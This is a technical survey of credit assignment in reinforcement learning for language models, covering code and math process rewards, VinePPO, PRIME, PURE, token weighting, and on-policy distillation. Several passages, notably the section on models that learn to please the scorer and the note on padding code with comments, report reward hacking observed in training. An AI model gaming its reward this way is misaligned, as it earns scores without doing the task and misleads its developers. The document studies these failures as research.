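### Unexecuted lines and execution traces

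An older method spares only the code that cannot have caused the failure. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with PPO and masked every token that the tests never ran. In one example, a test input executed only 75% of the program. The full method, which also starts training from partly written solutions, solved 36.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 35.5% without the mask. The mask helped more when added to plain PPO on its own, raising the score from 31.7% to 34.6%.

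In the off-by-one example, this mask would change nothing, because a test with n = 4 runs all five lines. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) introduces EGCA, a method that uses more of the information from a run. When a program runs but fails a test, EGCA runs a reference solution on the same input and records the variables of both programs at each stage. A second language model, the debugger, compares the two records to find the stretch of code where they first differ, and EGCA applies the whole penalty to that stretch.

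With n = 4, the faulty `sum_to` and a correct version both reach a total of 6. The faulty one then leaves the loop, while the correct one continues with i = 4. The two versions therefore first differ at the third line, and the return statement is not blamed.

EGCA keeps the total penalty the same regardless of where in the program it is applied, so its ablation is close to a fair test of whether the penalty's location matters. The scores are pass@1.

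| Where the penalty falls | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| first difference | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| random executed stretch | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| whole program, as in GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |

Using the first difference scored 2.5 points higher than using a random location on HumanEval, or about four problems, and 1.8 points higher on MBPP. The runs were not repeated, so some of this gain could be chance. The gain also depends on the debugger. With a 1.5B debugger instead of the usual 7B one, the scores were 78.9 on HumanEval and 66.1 on MBPP, no better than plain GRPO. GRPO had not lowered the starting model's scores of 78.6 and 65.4, so here too there was no lost ability to restore.

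### Tests for each function

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates code one function at a time. A large model splits a reference solution into several functions and writes tests for each. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies. The method tests each of these functions by inserting it into the reference solution, so that mistakes elsewhere in the trained model's code cannot affect the result. The loss applies KTO to the whole program and to each function.

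They also checked whether the labels find real faults. In failing programs with both good and bad functions, they replaced the functions that had failed their own tests with the reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing random functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. None of the token weights tested in mathematics has such direct support.

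The benefit for training was much smaller, as these scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct show.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.9 | 61.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Target-DPO (IterPref) | 80.5 | 63.0 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 83.5 | 62.4 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| KTO with function labels | 83.5 | 63.0 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

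KTO solved 17 problems on BigCodeBench Hard, and 19 with function labels. IterPref's method did no better than DPO on this benchmark, but it was trained on its own data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

The small gain may come from labelling hidden faults that whole-program training rewards in passing programs, rather than from sparing correct code. Some programs passed the full test suite although one of their functions failed its own tests, and a few failed although every tested function passed. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored the function labels in these cases, the scores fell to 11.5 on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.9 on LiveCodeBench, almost the same as KTO. By their definition, failing programs with a mix of good and bad functions kept their function labels in that run, so training could still spare the good functions.

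Running the tests was also necessary. When GPT-5.4 mini judged the functions instead, its labels matched the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on those labels lowered the scores.

### Line labels for partial programs

A process reward model for code has to judge a program before it is complete. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) call an unfinished program correct if any of 20 completions by the model passes all the tests. They use a binary search to find the first line after which all 20 completions fail. For a 30-line program, this takes about five rounds of sampling instead of 30.

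In the off-by-one example, the label could mark `return total` as the error instead of the faulty loop. A completion that starts after the loop can still end with `return total + n`, which gives the right sum. If one of the 20 completions does so, the third and fourth lines count as correct. Because the label depends on whether the model can still recover, it does not always mark the line where a programmer would see the mistake.

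Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on such labels and used it in PPO to reward each line and to initialise the value function. With Qwen2.5-7B, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 27.5 under plain PPO to 28.5 with line rewards, 29.6 with the value function initialisation and 30.1 with both. The reward model helped with responses longer than about 100 tokens but had little effect, or a slightly negative one, on shorter responses.

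The model also learned to exploit the line rewards by writing extra lines, especially comments, which are easier to get right than code. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues divided the reward by the number of lines and gave comments a neutral label. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes another way to get line labels, in which a teacher model alters or rewrites individual lines.

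### Faults without a clear location

Locating faults accurately helps more when outputs are longer. *BoostAPR* (2026), on automatic program repair, calculates that if only 20 of a patch's 100 tokens are actual edits, perfect credit assignment would reduce the variance of the gradient fivefold. But a fault in a large program may involve several places, or code that the model never wrote. For example, a button on a web page may do nothing because the function behind it is missing, and missing code leaves no trace when the program runs.

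*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces successful actions to the code that contributed to them. That code gets a larger reward if the whole page scores well and a smaller penalty if it scores badly. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) starts from a diagnosed failure and widens the suspect region to related functions, event bindings and variables. The wider region is more likely to include the whole fault, but IterPref's results suggest that penalising even a few extra lines can hurt performance.

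Many faults also have several valid repairs. If the repaired version of `sum_to` ended with `return total + n`, a line comparison would mark the return statement, not the loop. Either location is defensible, but the model would learn a different habit from each. EGCA has a related problem because it derives structural rules from its reference solution, and a program that breaks them gets no reward even if it passes every test. Kumar and colleagues believe such cases are rare and suggest exempting programs that pass.

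Every method here depends on its tests. A test suite that checked only `sum_to(0)` would pass the faulty function, which would then become a chosen response. Even the carefully filtered function tests of Nechnech and colleagues caught only 92.6% of deliberately altered implementations.

Other programs are wrong as a whole. Suppose a program has to pay an amount with as few coins as possible and always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. Every line follows the plan correctly, but the plan is wrong, so a repair would replace most of the code. Penalising the whole approach is reasonable here. IterPref's data largely exclude these programs, because Wu and colleagues discard programs that GPT-4o cannot repair in five rounds and also discard pairs with long changes. The data of Nechnech and colleagues likewise favour problems that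 divide neatly into functions. The reported gains therefore come mostly from the faults that local penalties suit best.

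## Process rewards and credit assignment in online reinforcement learning

When a model trains on its own fresh solutions, giving all tokens equal credit penalises many sound steps in a single update, but on average the updates still point in the direction that raises the success rate. Finer credit assignment can make the updates less noisy, so that training needs fewer samples, but there is little systematic error for it to correct.

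A process reward model, by contrast, adds rewards for steps that look right, and the model being trained can learn to collect those rewards without solving the problem. So whether a finer signal helps depends heavily on where the step values come from.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps. Their evidence that step labels beat outcome labels comes from ranking finished solutions. In one experiment, they used a large process reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models, each of which then picked the best of 500 solutions. They report that models trained on step labels picked better solutions than models trained on outcome labels, at every amount of data they tested.

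Outcome labels from the large model worked noticeably better than those from checking the final answer, probably because the large model can reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels over answer checking may therefore come from rejecting such answers rather than from locating mistakes. Ranking solutions does not change the model that writes them, so these results do not show what happens when that model adapts to the scorer.

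### A continuation estimate with numbers

Sampling can estimate the value of each step without labellers. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) stops a solution after each step, has the current model finish it nine times, and uses the share of correct answers as the value at that point. A step's advantage is the difference between the values after and before it.

The table applies this to the pens problem, where the third step of the wrong solution contains the error 42 + 6 = 46. The counts are invented. The GRPO column is calculated assuming that six of eight sampled solutions to the problem were correct.

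| Point in the solution | Correct continuations | Value | Advantage of the step just written | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before step 1 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | | |
| after step 1 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −1.73 |
| after step 2 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | +0.11 | −1.73 |
| after step 3 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −1.73 |
| after step 4 | finished, wrong | 0.00 | −0.11 | −1.73 |

VinePPO gives every token in a step that step's advantage, so the tokens in step 3 receive nearly all of the negative advantage. The small positive advantage for step 2 depends on a single continuation and is just noise, since a value near 0.5 estimated from nine samples has a standard error of 0.17. These errors average out over many solutions because the estimate is unbiased no matter how few continuations the method samples.

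The four advantages add up to −0.78, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.78. GRPO applies its full penalty to every step, so it penalises the solution much more heavily in total, unless the implementation rescales the advantages. VinePPO and GRPO may therefore differ in both the size and the location of the penalty. A comparison between VinePPO and PPO is easier to interpret, because both methods estimate a value at each point and differ only in how they do so.

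### VinePPO at equal samples and equal time

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two mathematics models that are now old, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. Every method trained on 64 solutions per problem. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and a version of DPO on both models and both datasets, and its lead was wider on MATH, which has harder problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

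The extra sampling made each update take up to five times as long on the small model, RhoMath, and up to twice as long on the large one, DeepSeekMath. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on RhoMath and two thirds of the time on DeepSeekMath, using the same hardware and settings tuned for PPO. This is the best evidence at equal compute that better step values speed up learning from a checker.

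The comparison with GRPO is less even because the 64 solutions per problem exclude the continuations, which VinePPO uses only to estimate values. For eight solutions of six steps each, sampling nine continuations from each of the five intermediate points gives 360 in total. They average about half a solution in length, so the model generates the equivalent of 180 extra solutions to train on eight. GRPO could have used some of that computation to train on more samples, and Kazemnejad and colleagues compare running times only with PPO.

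GRPO does so well without a value network partly because PPO's value network is inaccurate, so removing it loses little. Given five possible next steps, PPO's value network picked the best one only about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is least like its training data. In a sample of MATH solutions, there was also often little credit to divide, because most steps barely changed the chance of success.

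### Math-Shepherd and noisy labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used continuations to label the steps for training a process reward model. A separate 7B model finished each partial solution eight times. A step's "soft" label is the share of these endings that are correct, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one is correct. They trained the reward model on the hard labels, then used PPO with a reward at the end of each step.

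With step rewards, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. For LLaMA2-7B, the gaps were similar on GSM8K and smaller on MATH. Both rewards came from learned models, so the experiment does not compare step rewards with a checker, which current training on mathematics normally uses.

The hard label can mark a wrong step as good because it takes only one correct continuation. In the pens example, one of nine continuations recovers from "46", so the wrong step would count as good. If a model recovers from a mistake 5% of the time, the mistake gets a good label with probability $1 - 0.95^4 = 0.19$ with four continuations and 0.34 with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same tendency when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of steps with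 four continuations, and agreement fell as continuations were added. The soft labels kept improving, but a reward model trained on them was no better at ranking solutions than one trained on hard labels.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a language model acting as judge produces better training data for process reward models than continuations do. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate these models by how well a policy learns from them, not by their accuracy on labelled steps.

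Math-Shepherd's results point to a possible reason. Before PPO, using the reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions solved 37.3% of a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, it solved 41.1%, which was less than the majority vote's 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

### Implicit rewards and PRIME

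PRIME, a 2025 method, needs neither step labels nor continuations. It builds on DPO's implicit reward, which splits into one term per token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a model can learn such rewards from outcomes alone. In the most effective version, training treats the total over the response as a prediction of whether the answer is right:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,c\,\log\sigma(R_\phi) - (1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(R_\phi)\big), \qquad R_\phi = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

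Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, which is separate from the policy. The term for each token is its process reward.

PRIME keeps this reward model up to date during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy writes several solutions per problem and a checker marks them. PRIME uses the marks to update $\pi_\phi$, which then scores every token. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a token's advantage combines the process rewards with the checker's outcome reward, using the other solutions to the same problem as the baseline. Unlike GRPO, PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation. Because the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest solutions, it is less likely to fall behind as Math-Shepherd's did.

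The quality of the token rewards depends on how the loss happens to divide credit among tokens, which is as uncertain here as in DPO. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) lists their limited faithfulness as step-level supervision among the problems that require new methods. Adding step-level training data in *Free Process Rewards* did not improve the reward model further, possibly because outcomes already contain the necessary information, or because the test used, best-of-N ranking, depends mostly on the total reward. PRIME is also limited to tasks where the outcome is simply right or wrong, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out.

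*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) tested a released PRIME model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for the paper's own model, which was trained from the same base with a checker and no process rewards. The training data and recipes also differed, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the PRIME method.

### Models that learn to please the scorer

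Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a clear example, in which an agent was trained with a process reward model built from 10,000 trial runs. The process reward rose throughout training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

Cheng and colleagues blame the usual return, which adds a step's own reward to all later ones. A solution can then gain reward by including more steps that score well. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the solution, the return is

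$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose the four steps of the pens solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.2. Before subtracting any baseline, the two rules give these returns:

| Step | Score | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 2. 60 − 18 = 42 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 3. 42 + 6 = 46 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 4. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

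Opening the solution with ten more harmless remarks that score 0.9 each would add 9 to its return under the sum and nothing under the minimum. But the minimum also penalises the two correct steps as much as the mistake. PURE approximates the minimum with a smooth weighting, which changes the numbers here by less than 0.01 at the setting used in the experiments. It therefore penalises correct steps before an error but not the steps after it, so any success it has is not evidence that sparing the earlier steps helps.

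The experiments used about 8,000 MATH problems and a process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| checker | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| step scores, plus checker on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

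With the sum, training collapsed at step 25 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and by step 80 the average was around 30, well below the starting model's. With the minimum, step scores did about as well as the checker and reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

The mixed run's average of 53.3 is ahead mostly because of one small test, AMC23, where it solved 33 of 40 problems and the checker run solved 24. Without AMC23, the mixed run averages 46.0 and the checker run 45.3. On the other two models, the mixed reward still leads by more than three points without AMC23, so the benefit does not look like pure chance. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved checkpoint of each run, which favours methods that do well before deteriorating. The choice of models also raises some doubt, since *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially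 even with random rewards, whereas Llama and OLMo models do not.

The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run on step scores alone, the checker's reward fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- Under the sum, the model wrote only preliminary thinking and never solved the problem.
- With a baseline that penalised responses with more steps, it put everything into one enormous step.
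- In the last kind, it produced an empty response or an irrelevant one such as "Happy Birthday". The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so a harmless remark scores well.

Adding the checker on a tenth of the problems kept the main runs stable. But at step 361 of another run, with the process rewards doubled, the checker began wrongly passing long, repetitive responses that had correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

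*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later reran PURE's three reward set-ups and had more trouble with reward hacking. On both 7B models, it set in so quickly in some runs with a reward model trained on human labels that there was nothing to evaluate.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper had already listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, general reasoning has no clear division into steps. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline. The paper still described such models as useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The first and third objections don't apply to VinePPO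 in the same way, because it can start a continuation anywhere and has no learned scorer, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the reasoning.

### Token weights inside GRPO

Other methods keep the outcome reward but vary how strongly it affects the update for each token. The simplest version uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University found in 2025 that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training on all of them for Qwen3-8B, and better for the 14B and 32B models. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

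This makes sense because the gradient of the log-probability is already close to zero for near-certain tokens, so leaving them out should make little difference. The finding is limited as evidence about credit assignment, because high entropy marks where the model makes a choice, whether or not the choice was a mistake, and all the selected tokens in a wrong solution still get the same penalty. It does show that a model can learn to reason well without any direct signal on most of its tokens.

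Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, or DATC, try to find the tokens that matter for the reward. For each token they estimate $d_t$, the change in the reward model's score if the policy made that token slightly more likely. The estimate comes from the reward model's gradient with respect to its input, traced back through the policy's token probabilities. With $T$ tokens, a response advantage of $A$ and a temperature $\tau$, token $t$ gets the advantage

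$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

For a bad response of four tokens with $A = -1$, $\tau = 1$ and $d$ values of 0.5, 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.51, 0.51, 2.29 and 0.69. The third token, which the reward model marks as one to make less likely, gets more than four times the penalty of the first. The weights always average 1, so the mean advantage stays the same. In the experiments, each weight was capped at 4. In one training response, which guessed the name of a search engine from too few clues, "Google" got a high weight.

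DATC and GRPO started from the same checkpoints and sampled the same number of responses, but DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The table shows win rates in two chat tests for the base version of Qwen3-14B after light SFT.

| Token weights | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| equal, as in GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, shuffled within each response | 32.6 | 27.0 |

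The last row, with shuffled weights, is the control that GAW-PO's experiments lacked. Shuffled weights did worse than equal ones, so the location of the credit mattered a great deal in this setting. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, DATC's lead over GRPO shrank to about a point on each test, which is within the variation between runs.

Hu and colleagues trained on general instructions with a learned reward model and ran no tests dedicated to mathematics or code, so these results provide little evidence about either. The method also needs a reward model with a computable gradient, which answer checkers and unit tests lack.

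Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that finer credit assignment is not always better, because when the only reward is a noisy score for the whole response, dividing it among single tokens can amplify the noise. They estimate each sentence's contribution by replacing the sentence with alternatives and measuring how the score changes, and then allow only limited differences in credit between tokens in the same sentence. Their argument applies less when the reward comes from checking the answer, because that reward is nearly free of noise, although each token's share of it remains uncertain.

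### When outcomes contain enough information

The experiments don't settle whether outcome rewards are harder to learn from in principle. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, they are at most slightly harder to learn from than process rewards. The proof concerns learning from a fixed dataset of solutions, where the learner receives either a reward for every step (process supervision) or only the total of those rewards (outcome supervision).

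The main condition concerns coverage. Suppose we want to evaluate a new policy using solutions from an old one. For every situation and every action in it, compare how often the two policies get there and take that action. The largest of these ratios, $C$, measures how well the old data cover the new policy. Fitting step rewards to the observed totals by least squares then gives an error in the new policy's estimated performance of at most about

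$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. Methods that see every step reward also need an amount of data that grows with $C$. Having only the totals costs an extra factor that is polynomial in $H$, not exponential.

In a single solution, one step can be scored too high and another too low while the total is still correct. But if many solutions pass through the same situation, with different steps before and after it, the errors before it would have to cancel the errors after it in every combination. That is possible only if the total error on each side is nearly the same whichever steps were taken.

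Covering single situations is a much weaker requirement than covering whole solutions. If a new policy makes each of 50 independent choices with probability 0.6 where the old one used 0.5, the probability ratio is 1.2 for any single choice but can reach $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,000, for a whole solution.

Language models largely lose this advantage. Each token is chosen in a situation that includes all the preceding text, so once two solutions differ, they never return to the same situation. Covering single situations then amounts to covering whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss DPO. The theorem still holds, but its bound may be too large to be informative for realistic amounts of data. The bound would be more informative if models treated different texts that reach the same intermediate result as equivalent, which they probably do to some extent.

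The result also leaves out how the required sample size grows with $H$. If it grows in proportion to $H^3$, ten steps require a thousand times as many samples as one. The result also assumes the best possible use of the data, which may differ from how GRPO or DPO uses it. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms.

Their theorem covers only fixed data. For online learning, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if some fixed distribution covers all the policies under consideration. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes needs exponentially many samples in the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards needs only polynomially many. Step rewards can therefore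 be essential for efficient learning, but nobody has shown that mathematics or programming problems resemble this construction.

Jia and colleagues also proved a result about continuation estimates that helps explain why some step rewards are safer than others. Rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, leaves the best policy unchanged whichever model writes the continuations, but rewarding it by the success rate itself can change the best policy. Suppose a problem has two steps. Approach A succeeds only if the second step is right, which the current model manages half the time. Approach B succeeds 80% of the time whatever the second step is. The best policy picks A and gets the second step right. Adding up success rates gives A a reward of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 even with a perfect second step, and B a reward of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so training would favour B.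 If the current model picks each approach half the time, its starting value is 0.65, and the advantages add up to 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B, which correctly ranks A first. Math-Shepherd rewards steps by their success rate, while VinePPO uses the advantage.

The theorem assumes that the total contains everything that matters about the steps. A check of the final answer does not meet that assumption if we also care whether the reasoning is sound. In the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback gave about the same rate of wrong final answers with far fewer labels. To get the steps right as well, they needed process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Their best methods cut the share of correct answers that contained a reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%, and the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8%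 to 12.7%. Most experiments in this field measure only the final answer, so they would not detect a drop in reasoning errors among correct answers.

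## Recovering lost ability with per-token teacher signals

When later training has lowered a model's scores in mathematics or programming, its developer usually still has a checkpoint from before the drop. On-policy distillation can use that checkpoint to restore the lost ability. The weakened model (the student) writes responses, and the older model (the teacher) computes a probability for each token in them. The difference between the two models' probabilities for each token is used to train the student, so every token gets a training signal without error labels, sampled continuations or a process reward model.

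### How the teacher scores a response

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from October 2025, describes a simple version. The student $\pi_\theta$ samples a response, and the teacher $\pi_T$ processes the same text in a single pass. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

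"Reverse" means that the average runs over the student's samples instead of the teacher's. In practice, each token gets the advantage

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and an ordinary reinforcement learning update does the rest. The table applies this to three tokens of the wrong pens solution, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
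|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 6 = | 46 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| 46 | ÷ | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| 46 ÷ 2 = | 23 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |

The slip receives a large penalty. The wrong final answer, 23, becomes slightly more likely because it is half of 46. If the student had written the correct "48", to which it assigned a probability of 0.70 and the teacher 0.98, the advantage would have been +0.34. In both cases, the advantage can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

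Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real response. A question about ice cubes in a frying pan depends on noticing that they melt, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The tokens that began the misleading phrases were penalized, but the wrong final answer was not.

### Matching the teacher is not the same as finding the error

The distillation advantage measures only how far the student and teacher differ on a token, whereas a value function measures how the token changes the chance of success. If the student starts a solution with repeated addition 40% of the time and the teacher does so 5% of the time, this sound choice gets an advantage of −2.08, almost as large a penalty as the slip above. If the teacher makes the same slip as often as the student, the slip gets no penalty.

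The signal also leaves out a token's effect on later tokens, so a token that leads to errors later is penalised only if the teacher gives it a low probability. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, a token's advantage includes nothing from later tokens, and adding them did not improve results.

Distillation is fast once some model already has the ability. Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps because the slow part, discovering which solutions work, was already done.

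### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

An earlier checkpoint is a convenient teacher because it differs from the student mainly in what later training changed. Three experiments measured a loss of ability and then tried to reverse it by using an earlier checkpoint as the teacher.

| Student | Test | Before the loss | After later training | After distillation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
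| Qwen3-8B | IF-eval | 85 | 79 | 83 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, four stages | AIME 2026 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 21.3 | *ACLArena* |
| 1.5B reasoning model, five stages | nine tests of logic, mathematics and code | 49.1 | 45.5 | 49.9 | Qiu |

In the first, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with chat data. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions, as measured by IF-eval. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts recovered most of the loss, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

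In the second experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*ACLArena*, 2026) trained one model on mathematics, web search, online-shopping support and instruction following, in that order. Its score on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 6.5 to 25.8 in the mathematics stage, fell to 23.3 after search and 6.0 after shopping, then recovered to 10.2 in the last stage. They then used the checkpoint from the end of each stage as the teacher for training prompts in that stage's domain. This restored about 70% of the lost AIME points. Instruction following barely changed, and the shopping score fell by two points.

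Wang and colleagues also examined where the forgetting happened by having later checkpoints score text written by the mathematics checkpoint. Where that checkpoint had given nearly all the probability to one token, later checkpoints almost always ranked the same token first. The changes were concentrated at the few positions where its probability had been more spread out. This suits distillation, because its advantages are close to zero wherever the teacher and student agree.

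In the third experiment, reported in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026), a small reasoning model learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn. Its average score on the first three subjects fell from 49.1 to 39.5 during the safety stage and partly recovered during the instruction-following stage. A final 35 steps of distillation from the stored checkpoints, which took about an hour on four GPUs, raised the mathematics score from 32.7 to 37.3 and the code score from 61.2 to 66.5. Doubling the number of steps brought no further gain.

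Some of this forgetting may be a change in answer format. During the safety stage, scores fell most on BBH, a reasoning test whose scorer accepted only boxed answers. Earlier in the same run, the model scored 54.1 on BBH under that rule and 61.2 when the scorer also accepted the format from the model's logic training.

Qiu also tried to prevent the loss. Each new stage included some prompts from earlier subjects, with the previous stage's model as their teacher. With enough of these prompts, the final model scored 38.4 in mathematics and 67.5 in code, at least as high as the scores after the later repair. This took more training steps but required storing only one old model at a time.

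### Specialist teachers in large models

Large developers now use the same technique to combine skills. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill weakens others. Xiaomi therefore trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning and distilled them into one student. The student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on the 2025 AIME and from 77.5 to 83.2 on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the specialists' 93.9 and 82.6. The lower scores are the student's starting point, so this case shows a loss being avoided rather than repaired. The creative writing score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and on BrowseComp, a web search test, the student stayed six points below its best teacher.

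*GLM-5* (2026) describes a repair in the stricter sense. Its developers trained reasoning and general skills in successive stages, which can gradually erode earlier skills. In a final stage, they used the last checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers, with prompts drawn from those stages' training sets. The advantage comes directly from the teacher, so the method does not need GRPO's large group of responses per prompt. Qiu points out that the developers did not compare this with joint training on all skills at the same budget.

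### Cheaper repairs

Mixing in data like that used in earlier training prevents much of the loss. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training on documents alone cut the IF-eval score from 85 to 45, while replacing 30% of the documents with chat data kept it at 79. Distillation then raised the score by four points. No mixture preserved the original score, and neither did restricting the update to a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

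Even SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers lowered its IF-eval score at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab suggests this happens because each finite batch differs slightly from what the model would write on average. After the first updates, the fixed answers are no longer on-policy, and the errors accumulate.

SFT on successful solutions from specialists is another alternative. In *ACLArena*, it raised the AIME score to 22.3, slightly higher than distillation did, but cut IF-Eval from 84.8 to 53.6. That drop may be due more to the training recipe than to SFT itself. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) combined specialists in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuned each method separately. SFT on correct solutions transferred about as much of the specialists' ability as on-policy distillation,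 which used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours for training. Changing the learning rate alone moved SFT's validation score by up to 11 points, so a poorly tuned SFT baseline can make distillation look better than it is.

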